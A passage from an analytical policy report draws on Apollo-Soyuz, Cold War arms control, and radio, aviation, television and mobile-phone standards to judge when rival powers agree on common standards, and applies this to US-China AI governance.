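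The landing also made cooperation more attractive to Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, but the United States had now reached the Moon, so a joint flight would make the Soviets look like equals. Meanwhile, NASA was inviting Western Europe, Japan and other countries to join its next projects, which might leave the Soviet Union out. In March 1970 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, told a reporter that the agency had approached the Soviets 27 times in ten years with little success. The Soviet Academy of Sciences translated the reporter's article, and in May the Communist Party's Central Committee approved talks.

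The United States and the Soviet Union signed a space agreement in Moscow in May 1972. On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews shook hands in orbit.

*Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the mission's foundations to the late 1950s and says the mission was not a product of détente. This contradicts the common account, in which cooperation began after the race ended. The overlap in the people involved supports the paper's version. Paine first suggested compatible docking equipment in April 1970 to Blagonravov, who had negotiated the 1962 agreement.

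The earlier projects between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly exchanged data, and a decade of American offers had not produced a joint flight with a crew. The two governments agreed to one less than three years after the Moon landing. The easing of the race therefore probably helped a great deal, even though the negotiators relied on contacts they had made while it was most intense.

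Apollo-Soyuz is good evidence that a slowdown can help rivals cooperate. It is weaker evidence that cooperation will dominate, because NASA's main project in the 1970s was the Space Shuttle, which it developed as an American vehicle.

### The docking mechanism as a standard

Apollo-Soyuz also produced a compatibility standard for docking. Until then, both American and Soviet spacecraft had docked by inserting a probe on one craft into a cone-shaped socket on the other. Two craft that both had probes, or both had sockets, could not dock with each other.

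*The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project, describes the first technical talks, in Moscow in October 1970. The American engineer Caldwell Johnson argued that any new docking gear should fit any other gear of the same class. Johnson had proposed such a design for American spacecraft in 1967, but NASA rejected it because the existing equipment worked.

Each side had practical and political reasons to want the new design. It would allow either country's spacecraft to rescue the other's crew if they became stranded in orbit. CSIS says the film *Marooned* (1969), in which Soviet help saves American astronauts, partly inspired the project. Neither country wanted its spacecraft to play the passive part in front of a worldwide audience, and the design's matching halves let either craft take the active role.

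Each spacecraft had a ring with finger-like guides that fitted between the guides on the other ring. The active craft extended its ring until small latches caught the other craft, then retracted it to pull the two together. Stronger latches then locked them in place.

The American engineers wanted four guides and hydraulic shock absorbers, which were most likely to fail by leaking, so having more was safer. The Soviet engineers wanted three guides and electromechanical absorbers, which were most likely to jam, so having fewer was safer. They settled on three guides in late 1971 because the Soviets had already invested more in their design. The capture latches followed the American design, and the stronger latches followed the Soviet one. Each country kept its own shock absorbers, since the two halves only had to match where they touched. The teams tested small models together in 1972 and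 full-sized equipment in 1973.

Dividing the parts this way avoided much of the contest over whose standard to use, because each country could keep its own technology in its own half instead of adopting the other's complete design.

*The Partnership* calls the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz flight "only a first step", but American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again for 20 years. Only one Soyuz ever docked using the 1975 equipment. Soviet engineers later redesigned it for their own space shuttle, and American shuttles used the new version to dock with the Russian station Mir and then with the International Space Station. In 2010 the International Space Station's partners issued an international docking standard.

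China, which is not a partner in the International Space Station, also based its docking mechanism on the Russian design. According to a 2017 Chinese national standard, the mechanism conforms to the international docking standard. Yet American and Chinese spacecraft have never docked with each other, and CSIS proposes that the two countries confirm that their spacecraft can. A rival can evidently adopt a compatibility standard without an agreement, but the two sides still need an agreement to use it.

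### Space cooperation after 1975

The United States and the Soviet Union had planned to dock a shuttle with a Soviet station, but relations worsened, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States let the space agreement lapse in 1982, and the two governments did not sign another until 1987. The race to the Moon had not resumed, but disputes unrelated to space ended the cooperation. A slower technological race was therefore not enough to sustain it.

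The International Space Station has lasted much longer. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia had experience running space stations, and Washington wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile governments. Russia also agreed that year to follow international guidelines on missile exports and to restrict a sale of rocket-engine technology to India. Crews have lived on the station since November 2000, and the partnership survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

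Supporters of the prediction can cite the International Space Station as cooperation that followed the end of a rivalry. Those who favor securing a lead first can reply that Russia joined after losing the contest, when it needed money and had much less bargaining power.

Low competitive pressure did not lead the United States to cooperate with China in space. By 2011, China had flown only three missions with astronauts, and the United States was not racing it to the Moon. Yet that year Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special approval. China went on to build its own space station.

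The United States and China now lead rival lunar programmes. The United States has signed up dozens of countries to the Artemis Accords, whose signatories promise to make their equipment compatible. China and Russia are recruiting partners for the International Lunar Research Station. Thailand has joined both groups, much as Kazakhstan has joined both powers' groups on AI. Each power is building compatibility among its own partners, which supports the view that common standards can be part of a rivalry.

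### Nuclear agreements during the arms race

The first attempt at nuclear arms control failed while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. In 1946 a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal concluded that inspections alone could never provide security. They proposed an international authority that would own or control the most dangerous activities, such as enriching uranium. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. Under his version, no country could have vetoed punishment for violations, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

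The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical test of the lead-first view, and it counts against that view. Even a complete monopoly did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept American terms. Defenders of the view can answer that Moscow had good reason to think it could catch up, because it already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The offer led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, the year of Sputnik. The agency helps countries with nuclear technology and inspects their facilities to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. The Soviet Union resisted strict inspections at first but came to support them in the 1960s, because it also did not want more countries to get the bomb.

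Fear had its clearest effect after the Cuban missile crisis. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline. It became the model for later channels such as the US-China one for AI incidents. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis had made the test-ban talks, which began in 1958, more urgent, and public anger about radioactive fallout had also been growing for years.

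The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Fear had made both governments more willing to sign, but they agreed only to limits they could check from outside each other's territory, and both went on testing underground.

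The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 also came while both arsenals were growing. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, and neither superpower wanted more countries to follow. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. The other members accept IAEA inspections, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and receive help with nuclear energy. In Drezner's terms this is a club standard, written mainly by the powers it favours. Almost every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

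The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against them. Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying.

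SALT supports Goldstein and Salib's argument that evenly matched rivals have the most reason to call a truce. It also shows how a race can move to whatever an agreement leaves out. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

### Deep cuts and the end of limits

The deepest cuts in nuclear arms came as the Cold War was ending. In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in 1991 and limited each country to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules.

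Better political relations explain the timing of the START cuts more convincingly than diminishing returns, as the prediction would suggest. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute START to diminishing returns, since another warhead added little to a country's security once it could retaliate after any attack. But this had been true for about two decades before the cuts, so it can't explain their timing. The treaties also helped to improve political relations. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

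Arms control stalled after the Cold War, even though relations were calmer. The Conference on Disarmament and its predecessors, the main international forum for negotiating arms control treaties, produced a major agreement every few years during the Cold War. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Conference has produced none for more than a quarter of a century. Export controls also weakened, as Western countries replaced a strict system for restricting sales to the Soviet bloc with a looser one, the Wassenaar Arrangement. As a threat fades, companies push harder to sell and governments have less reason to stop them.

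The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of violations, the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes its decline. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

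Russia had offered to keep to the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned the offer down, and his administration said a new agreement should include China. China's arsenal is much smaller but growing quickly. The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

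A third power makes parity much harder to define. If the United States and Russia each insisted on having as many warheads as the other and China combined, both could be satisfied only if China had none.

The NPT, though still in force, is also under strain. In May 2026 its members failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes the failure to a deadlock over Iran. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START.

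On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks, which may be a hopeful sign. But the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

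### Which views the agreements support

| Agreement | Competitive pressure | View it fits best | Difficulty with that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysical Year, 1957–58 | Rising | None of the four | Scientists led it, and governments gave up little |
| IAEA, 1957 | High | Shared danger | Washington also wanted influence and customers for its reactors |
| Space accords, 1962 | High | Cooperation as part of rivalry | Scientists on both sides wanted the data |
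| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | High | Shared danger | Talks on a test ban began before the crisis |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | High | Agreement between equals | It banned weapons that neither side wanted |
| NPT, 1968 | High | Shared danger | It protected the nuclear powers' advantage |
| SALT and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Easing | Agreement between equals | Détente was beginning too |
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1972–75 | Low in space | Cooperation after the race | It relied on earlier contacts |
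| INF Treaty and START, 1987–91 | Falling | Cooperation after the race | The treaties helped to ease the pressure |
| Space station, from 1993 | Low | Cooperation after the race | One side had already lost |

Six of these ten cases began while the pressure was high or rising, so a slowdown is not necessary for agreement. During the race, rivals shared data and banned weapons they did not want. The more ambitious projects, joint space flights and the destruction of missiles, came only after the race had eased.

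The agreements made under pressure have also tended to last longer. The hotline, the test ban, the Outer Space Treaty, the NPT and the IAEA have survived, while the SALT, ABM, INF and START agreements have ended. The early agreements probably lasted because they required less of governments. A hotline is easy to maintain, whereas a limit on missiles becomes a burden as soon as a government thinks it needs more of them.

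### Precedents for limiting military technology

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for precedents for governing AI and found only one multilateral approach with a strong record for powerful military technologies. Under this approach, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few countries keep the technology, agree on how they may use it and stop it from spreading to others.

They found no clear case in which major powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that British analysts had judged would add almost nothing to the hydrogen bomb as a deterrent. It has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The ABM Treaty restricted defences that would not have changed the balance of power, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to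 look workable.

The INF Treaty and START are the most obvious objections to this finding, because both superpowers opened military sites to foreign inspectors. But the treaties limited weapons they had already built, and each country had plenty of others to rely on. Critics could argue that almost any weapon has some substitute, so the finding is partly a matter of definition. It is still a serious warning about limits on frontier AI, which would require both leading powers to stop developing something neither can replace. It does not apply to common tests or compatible products, which leave each side free to continue development.

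The NPT is also a bargain in which countries with a technology share its benefits in return for restraint by others. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI version could give other countries access to advanced models over the internet. The supplier would keep the weights and could refuse dangerous requests.

A serious weakness of nuclear sharing was that recipients could use the technology to develop weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Online access to AI would be easier to withdraw than a reactor, but that would make the bargain less attractive to countries that feared losing access in a dispute. Those countries could also use open models such as Kimi K3 instead.

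Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent for an American offer to share AI's benefits with China. But the countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were not the superpowers' main rivals, and many relied on a superpower for protection. China joined in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for the United States and China jointly restricting others than for China accepting a permanent American lead.

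### How AI differs

Governments built the bomb and paid for the Moon race, but private companies develop most frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because governments can fine companies and take them to court, while states often break treaties without punishment. They also warn that governments may take more control of AI development once they recognise its military importance. Politicians could slow the space race by cutting a budget, but AI companies can raise money from investors and customers even if governments lose interest.

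A ban on the most capable AI models would cost a country much more than a limit on warheads because the models are commercially valuable. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still use nuclear energy, but the same AI model can help a doctor, a programmer and a hacker. AI's commercial value may also help standards by leading exporters to demand common tests. The arms race offers little evidence on this because nuclear missiles were not commercial products.

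AI progress is also harder to observe. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, and people around the world watched the Moon landing on television, but a company can keep its best model secret. Disclosure is riskier too. A government can reveal how many missiles it has without making them less destructive, but if it reveals a software flaw that it plans to exploit, its rival can fix the flaw.

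Nobody yet knows whether AI will have the diminishing returns that made cuts in nuclear weapons possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one future in which developers learn to make a class of AI systems safe, and building anything riskier brings only a modest gain in capability. Governments could then stop racing with little loss, and might only need to keep the technology from spreading. In the other future, each more capable system still brings an advantage worth a serious risk, so rival countries could not ignore each other's new systems the way two superpowers with 6,000 warheads each could ignore a few more warheads.

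## How radio, aviation, television and mobile phones got their standards

Radio, civil aviation, colour television and mobile phones are better evidence about commercial standards than missiles and Moon rockets. In all four, companies competed for customers, governments backed their own industries, and engineers proposed common standards. If the prediction is right, the rivals should have agreed only after competition eased.

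### Radio before the Titanic

In the early 1900s the Marconi Company, based in London, led the market for wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code by radio, mostly between ships and the shore. Marconi made equipment and ran its own stations. Its operators took emergency calls from anyone but otherwise refused to exchange messages with ships that carried a competitor's equipment. A shipowner who wanted to reach the most stations therefore had to choose Marconi, and each new customer made the network more valuable to the next. The company argued that its competitors infringed its patents and had no right to use stations it had built at great expense.

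In March 1902 a Marconi station refused messages from a liner with German radio equipment. Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, was on board, sailing home from the United States. Germany responded by inviting other governments to a conference, which met in Berlin in August 1903.

*The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903) is an American delegate's account of the debate. Marconi's defenders said that it was too soon to make rules for a new invention, that the company had won its advantage fairly, and that handling messages from inferior equipment would spoil its service. Opponents answered that other systems worked just as well, that Marconi had refused to take part in competitive trials, and that a world monopoly would stifle research. The United States, France, Germany, Austria, Hungary and Russia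 voted against Marconi's policy. Britain dissented, as did Italy, which had a 14-year contract with the company.

Delegates from 27 countries met again in Berlin in October 1906. Britain and Germany were by then in a naval arms race, and Britain had launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought that February. Both countries nevertheless signed a treaty that obliged coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whatever equipment each used.

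According to the American ambassador, the delegates adapted this rule to accommodate Britain's contracts with Marconi (Tower, 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). A government could exempt some of its coastal stations if it provided others in the same area that served everyone. Most governments promised not to use this exemption.

Messages between ships caused a worse quarrel. The Americans wanted to make exchange compulsory there too, and Tower reported that the chief British delegate told them his side "would fight us tooth and nail". The Americans won the vote, and Britain nearly had to leave the conference. The delegates then moved the rule into a separate agreement that each country could choose whether to sign. According to the U.S. Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907), six countries did not join it: Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico,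 Persia and Portugal.

The 1906 treaty required naval and military stations to answer distress calls and to avoid interfering with other stations as far as possible, but otherwise let them use whatever equipment and methods they liked. Two countries building fleets against each other would probably not have signed without that freedom.

The United States had argued hardest for open exchange, yet its Senate took more than five years to approve the treaty. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, blames business opposition. One manufacturer told senators that "the art is young and should be allowed to develop unrestricted". The Senate changed its mind because the treaty's members withdrew America's invitation to their next conference, in London, in late 1911. A Senate committee reopened the question on 21 February 1912, almost eight weeks before the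 Titanic sank, and the Senate approved the treaty in April.

The companies were also starting to cooperate. *Wireless Rivalry Ends* (1911), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, records that Marconi and its main German competitor, Telefunken, had combined their businesses on German merchant ships. Those ships could now exchange messages with both companies' stations. In 1912 the two companies settled their patent dispute by letting each other use their patents worldwide, according to the *Monograph of the electrical industry*.

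This part of the story supports the prediction, because Britain accepted compulsory exchange between ships only after the company it was protecting had settled with its main competitor. But governments had agreed on the ship-to-shore rule five years earlier, while the companies were still fighting. The naval race between Britain and Germany was also still under way in 1912.

### Radio after the Titanic

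The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, and more than 1,500 people died. One ship had stopped for the night within about 20 miles, but its only radio operator had gone off duty after 16 hours of work. The Carpathia, 58 miles away, rescued 712 people. Howeth notes that the Carpathia's operator heard the distress call only because he was working late to pick up some news.

The London conference opened seven weeks later, on the date its organisers had set before the disaster. The treaty it produced, published by His Majesty's Stationery Office as *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913), made the exchange of messages between ships compulsory for every member. It allowed a company to introduce a system that could not communicate with older ones, but only if the incompatibility came from the nature of the technology and not from a device meant to shut competitors out. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph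 Conference (London, 1912)* calls the result an absolute recognition of the freedom to communicate. By then Marconi had given up its policy of refusing messages.

The disaster most clearly affected the safety rules. Certain ships now had to keep someone listening at all times, and the others at set hours. Ships needed emergency power that could run the radio for six hours, and a ship in distress could control all radio traffic around it. The delegates had no authority to make shipowners install radios, so they urged governments to agree on this separately. Governments took up the subject in a 1914 treaty on safety at sea.

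Howeth also rejects the common belief that the Titanic led to American radio regulation. A Senate committee had approved the bill before the ship sank, though the disaster ensured that it passed. Danger sped up agreement, as people who expect agreement to come from a crisis would predict. But diplomats could finish a treaty less than 12 weeks after the sinking because they had nine years of drafts and a conference already scheduled.

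The First World War then undid some of the commercial cooperation. The patent exchange between Marconi and Telefunken lapsed in 1914, and the companies began talks to revive it a year after the fighting stopped. By 1921 the leading British, German, French and American radio companies could all use one another's patents.

### Aviation

In November 1944, during the Second World War, delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago to plan for civil aviation in peacetime. In five weeks they agreed on most of the technical rules that international flying needed, but on almost none of the commercial ones.

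The United States had built large numbers of transport aircraft during the war, while Britain had concentrated on fighters and bombers. American airlines would therefore have most of the planes when the war ended, but Britain and the Commonwealth controlled many of the places where those planes would have to land. The Americans wanted airlines to be free to compete, whereas the British wanted an international authority to share out traffic, limit the number of flights and set minimum fares. Australia and New Zealand went further and proposed a single airline, owned by all countries, for the main world routes.

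The American Historical Association's *How Free Are the Skyways?* (1945) sets out the five "freedoms" that the delegates discussed:

1. To fly across another country without landing.
2. To land there for reasons such as refuelling.
3. To bring passengers and cargo from the airline's home country.
4. To take passengers and cargo back to the home country.
5. To carry passengers and cargo between two foreign countries.

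The fifth freedom caused the most trouble. On a flight from New York to Calcutta, some passengers would get off along the way, and without this freedom the airline could not resell their seats. With it, an American airline could compete for passengers travelling between Britain and India.

President Roosevelt appealed to Winston Churchill twice, the second time warning that Congress might be less generous with wartime aid. Churchill let his delegation complete only the technical arrangements. The conference offered two agreements, one with the first two freedoms and one with all five. By the end of 1945, 46 countries had signed the narrower agreement and 28 had signed the broader one, but the broader one was in force for only 12. The United States left it in 1946.

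The technical committees had a much easier time. By 13 November, the trade magazine Aviation News (1944) was reporting that technical rules looked like the conference's first success. Ten subcommittees wrote 188 pages of draft standards on subjects such as airworthiness, air traffic control and licensing. The conference also founded what became the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose treaty now has 193 parties.

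Countries handled signals and landing rights differently because they needed each other in different ways. A pilot landing abroad has to understand the local signals, so a country that insisted on its own would endanger its passengers. Separate deals on signals would also have been too complicated, since 52 countries form 1,326 pairs. Landing rights were valuable because a government could refuse them, and each extra American flight might take passengers from a British airline. This was the kind of contest over shares that Krasner describes. Two governments could also trade landing rights without waiting for anyone else, as Britain and the United States did in Bermuda in 1946. Countries went on to sign about 3,000 similar agreements.

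ICAO's rules left governments some freedom too. A country that cannot follow a standard may notify ICAO of the difference, and the Chicago treaty does not cover military aircraft.

The war had suspended most competition between airlines, so the 1944 Chicago conference is a good test of how a lull affects cooperation. The lull probably made the technical work easier, because few companies had networks to protect. It didn't produce a commercial agreement, because the American and British governments were already thinking about postwar competition. A pause in the AI race could have the same result if Washington and Beijing expected the race to resume.

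The Soviet Union refused its invitation to the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970, when relations with the West were improving and its airline was expanding abroad. Supporters of the prediction can fairly count its joining as a late success.

### Colour television

Western European governments had a chance to choose a single colour television system in the mid-1960s, because most of them had not yet started colour broadcasts. The three candidates all added colour information to a black-and-white picture.

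- **NTSC**, which American broadcasters had used since the 1950s, carried the shade of a colour in the timing of a wave. Small timing errors could turn a face green.
- **PAL**, from Telefunken in West Germany, reversed part of the colour signal on every other line, so that such errors largely cancelled out.
- **SECAM**, from France, sent the two parts of the colour signal on alternate lines. The television set stored one part until the other arrived.

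All three systems worked well enough for daily use, so governments could choose between them for political reasons. President Charles de Gaulle's government wanted France to be less dependent on American technology, and SECAM could bring in licence fees and give French manufacturers a protected market. The Soviet Union wanted closer relations with France and a system that was not American. In March 1965, days before an ITU committee met in Vienna to discuss a common European system, the two governments announced that they would adopt SECAM together. West Germany and most of its neighbours supported PAL. The United States already had millions of NTSC sets in use.

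The committee failed to agree in Vienna and again in Oslo in 1966, and it published descriptions of the different systems instead of recommending one. In 1967 Britain and West Germany began broadcasting in PAL, and France and the Soviet Union began broadcasting in SECAM. In Drezner's terms these were rival standards whose backers recruited other countries. Much of Eastern Europe followed the Soviet Union in adopting SECAM, as several former French colonies followed France.

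Patents gave some companies a reason to prefer separate television standards. Telefunken at first used its PAL patents to restrict Japanese manufacturers to exporting only smaller PAL sets to Europe, which protected European factories from their strongest competitors.

The split lasted more than 40 years. American stations largely stopped analogue broadcasting in 2009, France in 2011 and Russia in 2019. For most of that time colour television was a mature product with a settled design, and competition had shifted towards price. According to the prediction, these were good conditions for a common standard, but none emerged.

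After the Cold War ended, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic switched from SECAM to PAL during the 1990s, which suggests that political alignment had mattered more to them than the merits of either system. But France and Russia kept SECAM, and digital television split again into American, European, Japanese and Chinese transmission systems. The American, European and Japanese systems did share one component at first, MPEG-2, a method of compressing video that ISO, IEC and ITU had developed together.

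### Mobile phones

Europe's early mobile networks were incompatible, so a phone from Sweden did not work in France. In 1982 the European telephone administrations set up a group to write a common digital standard, which became GSM. France and West Germany preferred a different radio technique but gave way in 1987. Operators from 13 countries then promised to build GSM networks, so manufacturers knew before they had designed the phones that they would have a large market.

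American regulators let each operator choose its own standard. Several chose CDMA, developed by Qualcomm. GSM gives each call its own time slot on a radio channel, while CDMA sends many calls over the same channel at once and separates them by code. An American with a CDMA phone usually could not use it in Europe.

ITU hoped that the third generation of mobile phones, known as 3G, would have a single worldwide standard. It ended up approving several, three of which mattered commercially:

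| 3G standard | Main supporters | Where operators used it |
|---|---|---|
| W-CDMA | European and Japanese companies | Most of the world |
| CDMA2000 | Qualcomm and American operators | North America and parts of Asia |
| TD-SCDMA | The Chinese government and Datang, a state-owned company | Almost entirely in China |

China wanted to pay less in royalties to foreign companies and help its domestic industry get started. It issued no 3G licences until January 2009, by which time its own standard, TD-SCDMA, was ready. It assigned TD-SCDMA to its largest operator, China Mobile, and the two foreign standards to two other Chinese operators.

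The division ended with the fourth generation. In November 2007 Verizon, the largest CDMA operator in the United States, chose LTE, the successor to W-CDMA. Vodafone, a British company that used GSM and W-CDMA, owned 45 percent of Verizon's mobile business. A year later Qualcomm stopped work on its own competitor to LTE. The first LTE specification was complete in December 2008 and included a version in which phones alternate between sending and receiving on the same frequency, as they did in TD-SCDMA, so China could keep the method it preferred within the common standard.

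Mobile phone companies agreed on LTE while competing fiercely over the phones that would use it. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and within a few years Nokia, then the largest phone maker, had lost its lead.

5G is an even better test, because governments were also in conflict. 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations from Asia, Europe and North America, wrote the specifications. In November 2016 its members argued over how to correct transmission errors. Huawei wanted polar codes and Qualcomm wanted a method called LDPC. The members settled on LDPC for users' data and polar codes for control signals. The Apollo and Soyuz engineers had divided the parts of their docking mechanism in a similar way.

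The first full 5G specification appeared in June 2018, as the trade war between the US and China was beginning. In May 2019 the US government restricted exports to Huawei. American companies worried that even discussing technology in the same meeting as Huawei might be illegal, and some held back. The US Commerce Department solved this in June 2020 by allowing them to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. 3GPP finished the next version of 5G the following month.

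A common technical standard makes it possible for a government to buy equipment from a rival, but the government may still refuse. The United States, Britain and Australia all ban Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks, although those networks follow a common standard that Huawei helped to write.

### Scale, roaming and patents

Scale was the main commercial reason for convergence. If a company spends $500 million designing a chip, the design adds $5 to the cost of each chip when it sells 100 million, but only 50 cents when it sells a billion. An operator with an unusual standard therefore has to pay more for its phones or accept fewer models. By the time operators were choosing a fourth-generation system, GSM and its successors had most of the world's subscribers, so CDMA operators could expect to pay more for phones if they stayed on a separate standard.

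Roaming, the use of a phone on a foreign network, added to the pressure. It brought operators money from visitors and showed customers which phones worked abroad.

Companies also needed a way to use one another's patents. For LTE, promises to license on reasonable terms and deals between individual companies did more than patent pools, in which several owners offer their patents in a single licence so that manufacturers don't have to bargain with each one. Pools for LTE opened only in 2012, and Qualcomm continued to license its patents separately. In radio, Marconi and Telefunken exchanged patents, which helped more directly because it removed Marconi's main excuse for refusing messages.

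### WAPI

China tried to use its large market to establish a security standard for wireless networks, WAPI, on its own. In 2003 the government announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to use it. Only a small group of Chinese companies had access to the secret encryption method, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor, and reveal details of its own products.

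Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China when the rule took effect, and senior American officials wrote to Beijing to object. In April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. It then proposed WAPI as an international standard, but ISO's members chose a competing design in 2006.

China retreated only partly. It had failed to replace the common standard, but from about 2009 it approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and manufacturers including Apple complied. The phones still worked with ordinary Wi-Fi, so the requirement cost manufacturers little extra and users lost nothing.

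### The cost of incompatibility

These cases fit better with how much users and manufacturers would lose without a common standard than with the state of competition.

| Decision | Was competition easing? | Cost of staying separate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-to-shore radio, 1906 | No | High | A common rule, with exemptions |
| Radio between ships, 1912 | Between companies, but not between navies | High | A common rule |
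| Aviation safety, 1944 | The war had suspended it | High | Common rules |
| Landing rights, 1944 | The war had suspended it | Low, since pairs of countries could bargain | Thousands of separate deals |
| Colour television, 1966 | No | Low for most viewers | Three systems |
| LTE, 2008 | No | High | One standard |
| 5G, 2018 | No, it was growing | High | One standard |

Television viewers mostly watched stations in their own country, and broadcasters could convert foreign programmes before showing them. Incompatible standards were mainly a problem for people near borders. Many East Germans, for example, had SECAM sets that showed West German programmes only in black and white.

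AI models resemble television more than telephones in this respect. A typical business application sends a model text and receives text back, and many model developers accept requests in much the same format. A company can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code, adjusting the instructions and checking the results. It can switch from an American model to a Chinese one even if the two governments haven't agreed on a standard. Users therefore put little pressure on governments to adopt one.

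Protocols for AI agents are more like radio between ships, because both sides have to use the same one. Commercial pressure is more likely to produce a common standard here than in any other area of AI, with or without a slowdown. However, translation software could connect two protocols, as converters did for television programmes.

Safety tests need a different comparison, because a model can work well for its users while helping someone else attack a hospital. Airworthiness rules are the nearest precedent. Under the Chicago treaty, a country recognises another's certificate for an aircraft if the requirements behind it meet ICAO's minimum standards. Governments accepted this partly because a badly maintained foreign plane could crash on their own territory. A dangerous open model can also do harm far from the country where it was made. But a certificate for AI models would be harder to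 enforce, because an airport can turn a plane away, while a government has much less control over a file that people can copy.

### Sunk investment

Sunk investment helps explain why Europe's split between PAL and SECAM lasted, but not why it began, because European broadcasters had little colour equipment to protect in 1966. Once millions of families had bought sets for one system, a government that changed to the other would have annoyed them for little visible benefit.

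Mobile operators avoided getting locked into a losing standard because each new generation of technology required new equipment anyway. About once a decade, an operator could switch standards using money it already planned to spend. Verizon, for example, built its LTE network alongside its CDMA network and moved customers over gradually.

Frontier models have an even shorter life, so companies have little reason to protect an old one. Their longer-lasting investments are in data centres, software written for particular chips, and staff who know one country's rules. Governments will also have investments to protect once they have built testing laboratories and written their methods into law.

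This history complicates the prediction that a slowdown would lead to cooperation. A plateau would give standards bodies time to catch up, but it would also give separate national systems time to become entrenched. Companies would keep each model longer, regulators would revise their tests less often, and switching to someone else's standard would waste more of what each had built. Fast progress makes standards go out of date, but it also gives rivals frequent chances to adopt a new one together. The best time to agree on a common method may therefore be before Washington and Beijing have each made their own test compulsory.

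### A shared forum

The governments that split over colour television all belonged to ITU, so membership of the same organisation isn't enough to produce a common standard. Companies in 3GPP had stronger reasons to compromise. They sent engineers to get their own inventions into the standard, and those engineers could trade one technical choice for another within a single package. 3GPP also publishes its work in successive releases, so a company that loses an argument can try again in the next one.

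American and Chinese experts both sit on SC 42, the AI committee at ISO and IEC, but leading AI companies have less reason to attend than phone companies had at 3GPP, because tests earn few royalties. Compulsory tests in several large markets would give them more reason to attend. Regular releases would also suit AI tests better than a document that takes years to write. The two governments could follow the model of the US Commerce Department's 2020 rule on Huawei, keeping their chip controls while giving engineers clear permission to work together on tests.

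### Triggering events

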